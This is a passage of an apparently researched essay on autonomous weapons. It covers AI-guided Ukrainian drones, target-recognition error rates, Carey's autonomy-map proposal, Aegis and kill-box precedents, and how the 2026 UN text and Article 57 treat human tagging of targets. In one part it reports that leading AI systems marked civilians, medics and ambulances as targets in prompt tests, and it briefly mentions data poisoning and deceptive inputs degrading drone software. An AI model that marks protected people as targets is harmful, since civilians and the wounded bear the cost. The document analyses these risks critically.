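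The Insider reports that the drone failed to fly around a building near the station and exploded there, so it did not kill these people by mistaking them for propane tanks. If its navigation and recognition had both worked, it would have hit fuel tanks at a filling station in a city, which could have killed more people. The main danger to civilians came from the location and target profile that people had chosen, and a more accurate classifier would not have reduced that danger.

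According to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until mid-2026, said that Ukraine had used strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses targets without any radio link to a pilot, but that the drone was not in mass production. As of August, nobody had reported deaths from these strikes. The strikes are hard to reconcile with the reported ban, unless it exempts trials or covers only some kinds of target.

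Some Ukrainian units already fly drones that can do more than follow a marked object. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade told 24 Канал in March that the AI on their Bumblebee drones helps pick out a specific target, lock on to it and guide the drone to impact, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. In October, however, Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) that people still make the decision to attack. Both statements can be true, because a unit may have a drone that can attack without a pilot and choose not to use it that way. But that choice is easier to abandon than a technical limit on what the drone can do.

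### The military case, and what it leaves to the machine

"Autonomous" covers quite different divisions of work in these four examples.

| Weapon | What people fixed before launch | What the weapon did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Search area, signal library, required confidence | Found a matching radar and attacked it |
| SPICE-250 in recognition mode | Target types, policy on secondary targets | Matched an object in the camera picture and followed it |
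| Ukrainian quadcopters, as reported | An area | Found and attacked whatever the software recognised |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, as reported | A filling station, types of object | Picked an object at the station |

No one has to look at the target while these weapons are in flight. They don't use a link to an operator during the search, so a jammer can't stop them by cutting it. The number of weapons in the air also no longer depends on the number of pilots. A crew can prepare and launch ten autonomous drones to search at the same time, which would take ten pilots with piloted drones.

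Weapons that find their own targets appeal to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Kramer reports in *Enter the killer robots* that Fedorov thinks machines should take over as much of the fighting as possible, and that countries with autonomous weapons "will be protected". Fedorov expects robots to empty the front-line strip of people. Some Ukrainian commanders find such talk remote from the war in the trenches. According to Mako, if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, its enemy will feel compelled to automate too, which leaves both less time to stop an escalation.

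Scale also changes the pattern of errors. If 1,000 pilots each judge one target and one in twenty gets it wrong, they make about 50 mistakes, with various causes in many places. A thousand drones with the same software and the same average error rate also make about 50, but the mistakes may all involve one model of farm vehicle in one district on one morning. An army that notices such a pattern can correct it in every drone with one update, which it can't do with pilots. But it is unlikely to notice if the drones send back no video.

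Decoys exploit the same uniformity. An inflatable tank may fool a pilot, but the pilot can ask an observer whether the tank has moved all week and warn other crews afterwards. A drone without a link has only its own sensors, and the next drone will make the same mistake unless someone changes the software first.

People are the hardest targets for these weapons. Fedorov argued that the risks are "not as high as you think", and his aides told Kramer that the technology mostly identifies equipment rather than soldiers. Limiting it to equipment would avoid many of the worst errors. But Fedorov also wanted to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, which gives the army a reason to use the technology to identify people too. Ukraine's archive of more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos already includes footage of people running or hiding as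 drones approach. Developers could use it to train software to find soldiers, or to recognise those who have stopped fighting.

The second is much harder. A wounded man lying still resembles a soldier taking cover. Someone who surrenders may run, then stop, drop a rifle and raise both hands. Software has to interpret this sequence as it happens, because a single frame may show only a person near a weapon. From a distance, a civilian carrying a long tool may also look armed.

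Software may recognise a protected person and still mark them as a target. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the US company Vals AI found leading AI systems marking civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. One comparison gave 14 systems the same AI-generated picture with two different prompts, one describing a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and the other describing the picture as a computer game image. Responding to written prompts about an artificial picture is very different from processing a drone's camera feed, so the result is weak evidence of any weapon's error rate. But a system that marks an ambulance as a target may have recognised it as an ambulance, and better vision would not prevent that error.

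A more cautious design would make the weapon abort whenever a strike might harm civilians or civilian property, though it would still have to detect the civilians first. Sari notes that this design is the least technically demanding but makes the weapon much less useful militarily, because it would have to abort even when a strike might only damage a civilian building.

### Could machines do better than hurried people?

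People under pressure did poorly in some of the cases already described, such as the misreported altitude on the Vincennes and the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's names. Software could improve on that in at least one way, because it can examine every frame.

A machine may also detect things that people miss. One Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the AI draws a box around a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. This is an advantage in detection, but a machine that detects more objects also has more chances to pick a wrong one.

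Software could contribute more in the last seconds of a flight, when the camera has its clearest view but a pilot who has lost the link cannot see it. A drone that kept classifying the object could abort if the supposed tank turned out to be a tractor. It could also fly closer before attacking, since it has no crew on board to put at risk. Neither use requires the software to choose the target. A pilot could tag the object, and the software could be limited to calling off the attack, so that the attack would depend on both the pilot's knowledge and a later check of the target.

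To show that a machine can replace the pilot's judgment, an army would have to test both on the same footage, with the same time limit, and check their answers against better evidence. The footage would need to include civilians, decoys, wounded and surrendering soldiers, and long stretches with nothing to attack, in roughly the proportions found in the field. Some of it should show places, seasons and disguises that the developers had never seen. The results should separate missed targets from wrongful attacks, because a machine that finds twice as many tanks as the pilot could otherwise score better overall even if it wrongly attacks more ambulances.

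Rare errors require large tests. If a machine makes a certain mistake in a share r of cases, the chance that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / r.

To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 varied surrender scenes without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. If people are wrong 5% of the time and the machine 3%, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 1,500 cases for each.

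An army could collect much of this evidence without letting a machine attack anything, by running the software in the background on drones that people fly and comparing what it would have struck with what the pilots did. Ukraine's archive offers a start, although footage from strike drones probably overrepresents the objects that pilots attacked. Pilots are also sometimes wrong, so someone would have to check a sample of their decisions against later evidence.

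Results from the field are harder to get. Mako points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators can't easily establish what happened or who was responsible. A second drone could film some strikes, but this requires an extra aircraft and a link that jamming may cut.

Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's defence ministry for planning more autonomous targeting while failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry cannot show that its machines kill fewer civilians than its soldiers did. Armies may not wait for such proof. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will replace human targeting completely. Those incentives are strongest where jamming is heavy and pilots are scarce,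 and a careful comparison is also hardest to carry out there.

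## Autonomy maps: labelling places and times instead of objects

A drone can still use a map it carries when jamming cuts it off from its pilot. Michael Carey's August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, which argued that approval of each strike can't be the main safeguard, therefore proposes a safeguard based on maps. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify each cell by risk, and set a time limit and a ceiling on how much a machine may decide there. Every weapon would carry certified ratings showing how far its testers trust it with particular tasks. The weapon would change mode by itself when it crossed a boundary or when a cell's time ran out. People would then label a place and a period, and nobody would need to have seen the object that the weapon attacks.

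### Why Carey would move the decision

Approving each strike takes a working communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. Carey thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three in a belt that a Ukrainian commander says extends about 25 kilometres on each side of the front. Carey accepts that approval can still work over fibre-optic cable or in quieter places, but wants responsibility to rest on choices commanders can make at human speed.

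One such choice is the weapon's "program", meaning the types of target it may attack, its rules and its level of autonomy. One fixed program is not enough, because a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight. Using the village's program for the whole flight wastes most of the benefit of autonomy, and changing the program on the way requires the link that jamming has cut. A map loaded before launch lets the drone switch programs in flight without receiving a message.

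Other writers support parts of this argument. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, argues that policy should define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of focusing narrowly on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

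Carey's map would also record an author, a time stamp and an expiry for each boundary, so investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified.

### Kill boxes, warships and search areas

Armed forces already attach rules to places and times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) sets out the American versions.

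| Measure | Effect | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-fire area | Any weapon may fire into it without further coordination | Usually a division commander or higher |
| Kill box | Forces may attack surface targets in it without further coordination | A component commander, such as the head of the land forces |
| Restrictive fire area | Fire beyond stated limits needs coordination | Normally a battalion or higher |
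| No-fire area | No fire, unless headquarters approves a mission or a force under attack from inside must defend itself | A unit of any size |

Any unit can forbid fire, but only a senior commander can permit units to fire freely. An autonomy map could sensibly use the same rule, letting a platoon lower the maximum autonomy allowed in a cell but not raise it.

A kill box spares a pilot from coordinating with other units, but the pilot must still identify the target, and the manual stresses that neither a kill box nor a free-fire area permits indiscriminate fire. But a cell open to autonomous attack would go much further than a kill box, because it would remove the person who identifies the target.

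Carey's other precedent is Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and many later American warships. It has four settings, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people carry out each engagement. Semi-Auto calculates how to hit the target and leaves the decision to a person. Auto SM automates more steps, but someone must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, the computer fires at whatever meets its conditions unless someone stops it. A captain can combine the settings, for example by using Auto-Special against cruise missiles and Auto SM against aircraft. The crew writes these rules months before a deployment, and only the captain may activate them or delegate that power in writing.

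Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine* that the Aegis rules sort radar contacts by position, course, speed, identity and reply to a friend-or-foe signal, so an aircraft doesn't become a target just by entering a dangerous sector. Aegis also has a crew close by. Scharre watched a demonstration in which sailors kept a hand on a key that disables the missiles, and destroyed a simulated missile in flight after Auto-Special had fired it. A drone without a communications link has no such crew. Carey accepts that a slow, mostly defensive ship with many people aboard is a poor model for a swarm, and offers the map for that reason.

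Weapons that search for targets have also long had limits on area and time. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gives two examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The risk of a wrong attack was extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

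### One flight through three cells

Carey names the village, the platoon and the open ground but does not describe a flight, so the flight details here are invented. A drone is rated to attack armoured vehicles on its own in open country in daylight. It takes off at 14:00, loses its link and detects a tank in each of the three places.

| Place | Ceiling | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Village | A person must approve each attack | Flies on, because nobody can approve |
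| Friendly platoon's position | No attacks | Flies on |
| Open enemy ground, 14:10 to 14:40 | Autonomous attack on armoured vehicles | May attack |
| The same ground after 14:40 | The drone's most restrictive mode | Flies on |

A drone with a higher rating might be allowed to attack in the village too, because Carey's scheme doesn't ban autonomy near civilians. The limit on autonomy is lower in a cell containing a hospital, but a system with a high enough certification may still choose targets there by itself.

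After 14:40 the drone is still in the air with explosives aboard. The restrictive mode stops it from attacking, but planners would also have to choose where it comes down.

All of this assumes that the drone knows where it is. Without satellite navigation, its position error grows as it flies. Carey's answer is to measure the drift and refuse certification for any cell that tolerates less error than the drone may have. The cost of this rule is easy to estimate. If position errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a drone that accepts a 1% chance of being on the wrong side of a line must stay

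margin = 2.33σ

inside it. Suppose σ is 2% of the distance flown since the last reliable fix. After 10 kilometres the margin is 466 metres, and in a cell three kilometres square the drone can use only 48% of the area. After 20 kilometres it can use 14%, and after about 32 kilometres none.

The target's position matters as well as the weapon's. Carey describes a weapon that changes mode when it crosses a line, but a drone over open ground may see a tank 500 metres ahead, inside the village. The ceiling for the tank's location would have to apply, so errors in estimating the tank's distance would also matter.

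### When civilians move in

If a family drives into the open cell at 14:15, an observer may report the car and the commander may close the cell at once, but the change can reach only drones that still have a link or haven't taken off. The drone's permission to attack doesn't depend on a link, so jamming can't revoke it, but the commander can't revoke it either once the link is lost.

The size of a cell and its time limit both affect this risk. If groups of civilians arrive at random, at a rate of a per square kilometre per hour, then

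chance that someone has arrived = 1 − e^(−aAT),

where A is the cell's area and T the time since anyone last checked it. The table uses an invented rate of one group per 100 square kilometres per hour.

| Size of cell | After 15 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 0.2% | 1% | 6% |
| 10 km² | 2% | 10% | 45% |
| 343 km² | 58% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The largest size comes from earlier American practice. According to ALSA, a US military centre that writes procedures for all the services, each kill box contained nine squares measuring 10 nautical miles on a side. Squares that big can keep aircraft and artillery apart, but they are far too coarse to separate a village from a field. In practice, civilians also arrive in bursts, such as when shelling stops or a neighbouring town empties, so a cell that was clear all morning may fill in ten minutes.

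Keeping such a map current would be hard. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) reports that in past wars, headquarters updated the order that carries airspace restrictions up to 12 times a day. At that rate, updates are two hours apart on average, and the chance of an arrival in the 10-square-kilometre cell within two hours is 18%. The order's software used a data format that was based on 2003 doctrine and had no code for a kill box. Units therefore couldn't carry out some of the instructions in the 2014 and 2018 manuals on their computers, and reviewers discovered this only in 2020. A test in 2021 produced a workable format, but staff still had to track by hand what each box currently allowed, and these boxes guided pilots who could look before they fired.

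### What the area label leaves out

Even a fully up-to-date map describes the cell, not the objects in it. Carey defines a low-risk cell as one with no civilians and no friendly forces. A wounded enemy soldier, an enemy medic and a crew climbing out of a tank with raised hands don't belong to either group, so a cell containing them still counts as low-risk, although the law protects all of them from attack. Restricting the drone to armoured vehicles removes some of these cases but doesn't help the crew, whom the drone's own software would have to detect.

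The map therefore relies heavily on the certified rating, which is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A manufacturer wants to sell the drone and an army short of pilots wants to use it, so both benefit from lenient testing. An enemy can also degrade the drone's performance after certification. ARI warns that data poisoning, inputs designed to deceive and electronic warfare can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

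Honest testers can still choose a misleading measure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. These made up 18% of its 11 engagements, according to the Center for New American Security's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Yet Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the campaign. The system would have looked excellent on a certificate that counted errors per aircraft observed, and terrible on one that counted errors per engagement.

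One of the Patriot cases also shows how a preset mode can surprise its users. A battery registered an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operator made the battery ready in case it had to fire. The battery was in an automatic mode, which the operator had forgotten or didn't know, so it fired at once. The missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. On Carey's map, the modes would change without anyone present, and a commander who misunderstood one could open a cell to attacks he never intended.

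People halted the Patriots after each accident, which kept the losses to single aircraft, but nobody could halt a group of unlinked drones that shared a flaw. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the United Nations expert group on these weapons lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. Carey's cells have no cap on engagements, but one would be simple to add and would limit the damage even if both the map and the rating were wrong.

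### Carey's replies

Carey concedes much of this, including that getting the labels right as the battle moves is "the real work" and that certification will never be perfect. But military staffs already gather the intelligence that the map requires, and commanders already weigh military gain against civilian risk. The main reply is that commanders can keep the number of decisions small enough for careful review by choosing how finely to divide the map, whereas the enemy largely sets the pace of individual strikes.

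The work needed to review an autonomy map depends on the size of its cells and how many are reviewed. A map of a 25-kilometre belt on the enemy's side of a 100-kilometre front would have 250 cells of 10 square kilometres each. Reviewing each cell for five minutes, 12 times a day, would take 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. Cells of one square kilometre could separate a village from the fields around it, but reviewing them on the same schedule would take more than 300 people. Commanders could avoid most of this work by leaving nearly every cell closed and reviewing only the few they want to open.

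Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time and would welcome maps drafted by software, as long as people make the final designations. Reviewing these drafts could bring back the hurried approval that the map was meant to replace. An officer who approves 250 proposed cells in an hour has about 14 seconds for each, and a careless approval, until it expires, covers every object that enters the cell.

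### Replacing object tags or adding to them

An area label can replace an object tag where almost everything that matches the target profile is a lawful target. The deep water CAPTOR was designed for was such a place, and the open sea during a naval war may be another. On land, an evacuated strip containing only enemy armour might qualify for a short time, perhaps an hour.

Elsewhere, the label works better as a limit on what a weapon may do than as a reason to attack. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* makes a similar proposal using three commands that air-defence crews already know. "Weapons free" allows attacks on anything not positively identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only on targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under this proposal, commanders could use the looser settings in a Taiwan Strait with little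 civilian traffic, but central Tehran would require "hold", with a person authorising each attack. Under "tight", the commander's choice of setting for the area determines how much evidence an attack needs, but that evidence must still be about the particular object.

A tag can supply that evidence without a link. Carey's argument against approving each strike in flight does not apply to choosing a truck before launch, because the drone can carry a picture of the truck along with the map. The drone could then attack only that truck, only inside an open cell and only before the cell expired. If the truck drove into the village, or a second truck like it appeared in the field, the drone would hold fire. It would find fewer targets than a drone free to attack any armoured vehicle in the cell, and would still need software good enough to recognise the truck again.

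## The law: does a human tag count as human control?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, already uses a person's choice of target to separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Under the directive, a pilot who locks onto one truck is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a commander who sends a drone to look for trucks of that kind is using an autonomous one.

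A weapon's class affects how much scrutiny it gets before soldiers receive it. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode do not. A tag can therefore exempt a weapon from this senior review, but not from the requirement for human judgment. According to the text that Scharre (2023) annotated, designers of both classes must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must provide controls that trained operators can readily understand.

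The two definitions overlap. In the January 2023 wording that Sari quotes, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" by itself, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has chosen. Ukraine's Bumblebee drone, which its users say can work with or without a pilot, could count as autonomous because of what it can do, even if pilots lock every target. Tan (2026) called for an update in July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A month later, Sari still cited the 2023 version as US policy.

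### What the UN experts adopted

The international text is newer and involves far more states, though it binds none of them. A group of government experts adopted it by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts certain weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by Sari, quotes the core of paragraph 25, which defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under subparagraph (b), a weapon with this capability still counts even if a particular attack kills nobody.

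Subparagraph (a) covers targets that people have chosen. Its first sentence keeps a weapon within the characterisation if people determined only a set of potential targets or the features those targets share. Under its second sentence, a system "is not included in this characterization" when the people planning or conducting the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". The quotations are from the draft that Singapore's delegate read aloud on 1 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

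Much depends on what counts as a "specific group". Shortly before the adoption, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read an explanation into the record, which is preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. A specific group is one that the attackers "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category and the weapon decides which members to attack, the weapon is still autonomous.

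Three days earlier, Norway's delegate had suggested that an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate would be a specific target, and that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group. But three individually chosen enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would be neither, so a weapon sent after all three would count as autonomous. This result is odd because a person has tagged each of the fighters but none of the tanks.

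The convoy example also leaves some of the target selection to the weapon. If a medical vehicle is travelling among the tanks, a weapon sent against the convoy might strike that vehicle even though nobody meant to target it. Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", which would have required a person to determine every member. Bangladesh's delegate argued that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, but the group kept the looser phrase.

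Ireland's delegate called the exception a loophole for another reason, arguing that a person's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. Brazil had proposed that people should also have to determine the moment and circumstances of the attack. Israel's delegate answered that it mattered who determined the target, not precisely when the weapon acted on that choice. China's delegate pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that no operator can set the moment of such an attack in advance.

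The Chair's explanation is about who determined the targets and includes no time limit. On that reading, a drone looking for one tagged truck stays outside the characterisation even if nobody has seen the truck for five minutes and several similar trucks are now nearby.

The word "identify" also caused trouble. Sari recounts in an article for the Lieber Institute that the group dropped it from the draft in May 2025, leaving "select" and "engage", and restored it that December. The CCW GGE LAWS draft of 18 December describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". If a weapon has to do all three by itself to qualify, a person who does any one of them might take it outside the definition. People do some identifying for every weapon, because someone has to write its target profile. Sari therefore recommended going back to two verbs, with "select" understood to include identifying,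 but the adopted text has all three.

### The duty to verify a target

Whichever class a weapon belongs to, its users already have a duty to verify the target under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military objective, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything with special protection. Sari notes that the duty is also customary law, so it applies to states that never joined the protocol.

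Sari divides verification into four parts, and the failed strikes and reported errors described earlier show that each can go wrong separately.

| Part of the duty | What attackers must do | Where it failed, or reportedly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find out about the prospective target | The Vincennes adviser did not read the altitude on his own console |
| Judging reliability | Decide how far to trust that information | Minab, where the record was years out of date |
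| Legal characterisation | Decide whether the law permits an attack on it | Lavender's training data, which included civil defence workers |
| Individuation | Confirm that the object about to be struck is the one they assessed | Kunduz, where the crew aimed at the wrong building |

Individuation is the part of the verification duty that matters most for tagging. Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular person or object, not to a category. National manuals support this reading. Denmark's extends verification to anything that sheds light on the specific nature of the person or object, and the American manual requires attackers to confirm that the object of attack is the intended target.

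A person who tags one truck can complete all four parts before launching the weapon. Someone who launches a weapon to look for trucks can decide beforehand that a category is lawful, approve the target profile and set the confidence a match must reach. But the weapon has to confirm the particular truck later, because none has been identified at launch.

### Can a machine finish the job?

Sari accepts that a human tag can count as human control, at least in principle. Article 57 does not require a human to carry out every step of the checking. With Harpy, people settle the legal characterisation before launch, and the machine does the other three parts. People remain answerable, and Sari would let them delegate a step only if they can predict how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it did.

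Sari would not delegate every judgment to a weapon today. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and Sari reports wide agreement that current systems can't do this. A weapon that encounters a case requiring that judgment could return control to a person, which slows the attack and requires a communications link, or it could break off the attack.

The Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) takes the opposite view. It says that machines may carry out technical tasks, but only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes in an autonomous weapon's choice of target after activation, people must decide this by the time they activate it. The ICRC treats every strike as an attack that began at activation. Whoever activates the weapon must ensure that any strike it could make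 would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

That is a severe test, and a little arithmetic shows why the ICRC pairs it with tight limits. Suppose m objects in the area match the weapon's profile, and each has a probability b of being a lawful target, independently of the others. Then

chance that every possible strike would be lawful = b^m.

The earlier comparison of target profiles used invented values for b of 99% for transmitting air-defence radars, 90% for tanks and 60% for lorries. With five matching objects in the area, the chance is 95% for radars, 59% for tanks and 8% for lorries. With 20 radars, the chance falls to 82%. A smaller area and a shorter mission reduce m, and restricting target types keeps b high.

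Sari has three objections. First, matching an object against a profile is already part of the verification that the law requires, so technical and legal tasks don't separate cleanly. Second, verification concerns a particular object, and at activation there isn't one. Third, the ICRC itself insists that attackers keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. If the attack starts at activation, the machine must do any gathering after that. Taken literally, the rule that only people may make legal determinations, and only before activation, would outlaw every autonomous weapon, and the ICRC doesn't want to go that far.

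The two positions are closest on what lawyers call military objectives by nature, such as warships and military radars, which are military however they are being used. If a commander has established that every radar of a certain model in the area belongs to the enemy, and that no civilians are near, finding one is largely a matter of fact, and a machine can do it without settling a legal question.

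The ICRC's example of the opposite case is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. Whether anyone may lawfully attack it depends on what it is doing at that moment, so a weapon that selects the bus has in effect made the legal judgment too. Sari shows convincingly that some checking has to happen after activation, but that doesn't mean a machine can do it well enough for the bus. The ICRC's approach is better as a guide to which targets people should select themselves than as an account of when verification ends.

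Neither side has this problem with a weapon sent against one tagged object, because a person has already singled out that object. But the weapon then has to stay on it, and the person's information has to remain accurate.

### The rules applied to four tags

| Tag | US directive | UN text | Weakest part of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on live video | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Individuation, if the track breaks |
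| Approved machine suggestion | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if approving counts as determining the target | Reliability and legal characterisation |
| Old database entry | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Reliability |
| Area label | Autonomous | Inside | Individuation by the machine |

The lock on live video is the easiest case to classify. The ICRC expressly excludes from autonomous weapons those whose autonomy lies only in navigation or in "locking on" to targets that people have defined in advance. If the picture is clear, the pilot can gather and assess the information, judge the target's status and mark the right object.

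However, the classification covers little of what happens after the lock. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Jamming can make that impossible after a lock, so the pilot has to weigh the risk beforehand, especially when the target is a person on foot. New Zealand's delegate similarly argued that the UN exception shouldn't exempt such weapons from safeguards that would otherwise apply.

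If the software loses the tagged target and picks up a neighbouring truck instead, the weapon has singled out a target by itself. It has then acted as an autonomous weapon, perhaps without anyone having tested it as one.

The opposite problem arises when a machine suggests a target and a person approves it. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted that an earlier UN draft would not cover software that only helps people decide on targets, such as the software Israel reportedly used in Gaza. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also excludes such tools. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, the people who approved the names it suggested checked them much less than a drone pilot usually checks a target, yet the proposed rules for autonomous weapons would not have applied.

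Article 57 applied to them, at least as customary law. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a unit under fire can do less checking than a headquarters can. But if, as one officer said, the army skipped fuller checks because junior militants weren't worth the manpower, it could have done more to verify its targets.

The person who chose a target from an old database entry may have done so years before anyone fired. A cruise missile sent to a building's coordinates is not an autonomous weapon under either text, because people picked that building. The ICRC endorses the International Law Association's warning that classifying objects in advance would undermine the duty to keep validating them. Checking recent satellite images of the school in Minab would probably have been feasible, so the strike could raise a serious question under Article 57 without involving an autonomous weapon.

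Of the four labels, only an area label, as in Carey's proposal, leaves the drone within both definitions of an autonomous weapon, because the drone itself finds the individual target. Under Sari's approach, this could be acceptable if the drone is predictable and reliable enough. The ICRC would also want civilians to be absent and a person to be able to intervene, but jamming would make intervention impossible.

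A commander could try to turn an area label into an object tag. Suppose the commander watches five tanks stop in a field, draws a small cell around them and calls them a specific group. That seems to fit the Chair's example of an identified formation. If a sixth tank then drives into the field, the drone cannot tell it from the other five. It is unclear from the text whether the weapon is still attacking the group or has begun choosing targets from a category.

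### Could a token tag take a weapon outside the definition?

Armies and manufacturers have a motive to include a human tag, even a nominal one, because it removes a weapon from the class that attracts the strictest proposals. A drone could search by itself, draw boxes around ten vehicles and let an operator accept all ten with one button, and the log would record that a person had selected every target.

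Under the Chair's explanation, an operator can't tag "enemy vehicles in this district" and call that a specific group, because the weapon would still decide which vehicles to attack. A manufacturer also can't change how a drone is characterised by describing it as a lock-on weapon. The Chair recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the experts had considered and rejected wording based on its design purpose.

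The ten boxes are a harder case, because a person did accept ten specific objects and the explanation sets no minimum for time, evidence or understanding. One could argue from the words "have themselves determined" that a reviewer who never looked at the picture has not determined anything. But those words come from a statement that the Chair read into the record, and the Chair called paragraph 25 itself a working characterisation.

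Sari's four parts suggest a better test. A person has determined a target if they, or someone whose work they have checked, have assessed the information about the object, judged that forces may attack it, and confirmed which object it is. An operator who glances at ten boxes and presses a button has at most confirmed which objects they are. The drawback of a stricter test is that some hurried but reasonable decisions in combat would fail it, and a weapon's legal class would then depend on how carefully its operator had worked.

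To some extent, a weapon's classification already varies with its use, because the exception in subparagraph (a) depends on what people did before a particular attack, while the weapon's capability stays the same. A drone that can either attack a target chosen by its pilot or search for its own falls outside the characterisation when the pilot locks it onto a truck, and inside it an hour later when the pilot lets it search. Investigators would need reliable logs to know which rules had applied to an attack. Lawyers who review the weapon before purchase would be wise to examine both uses.

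### What "operating together" means for a network

Earlier drafts of paragraph 25 described "functionally integrated" components. Sari thinks this meant parts that a weapon needs to work, as a missile needs its launcher. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair told the experts that the new phrase, "operating together", had the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely than that.

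In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack. The next attack may use a different sensor, computer and weapon, so the combination that counts as an autonomous weapon system would change, and people couldn't always say in advance what belonged to it. Because the text refers to capability, a sensor might count as part of the system merely because it could contribute. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons for legality, so states might have to review cameras and databases as parts of a weapon. Sari isn't sure that the experts intended this.

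A network also makes it harder to say whether a human tag counts. A scout may mark a howitzer on Delta's map without knowing that anyone plans to attack it. The exception covers targets determined by those who plan, decide on or carry out the attack. If a weapon took its target straight from the map, the scout would have identified the howitzer without deciding to attack it, and would not clearly belong to any of those groups. If a commander reads the entry and orders the strike, the commander has determined the target, and the weapon again falls outside the definition.

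The phrase "a human being operating the system" is also unclear. A drone with one pilot has an obvious operator, but in a network of several thousand contributors, the phrase could cover the person who places a symbol, the person who corrects it, or only the person who releases the weapon. A narrow reading would bring more networked attacks under the rules, because fewer people's contributions would count as intervention.

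### Who answers for a mistaken tag

Nobody in these debates seriously proposes that a machine could bear legal responsibility. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, welcomed draft language under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. It is harder to say which person should be held responsible. Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide on an attack, so a commander who uses a scout's map entry has to judge whether it is reliable and can't leave verification entirely to the scout.

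A wrong tag doesn't always mean someone broke the law. According to Sari, the appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. A pilot who locks onto a lorry because a dependable observer has just watched it unload shells may have acted lawfully even if the lorry turns out to be civilian, whereas one who locks onto the first lorry in view probably has not. But ignorance isn't always an excuse, as the US commander's finding after the Kunduz hospital strike showed.

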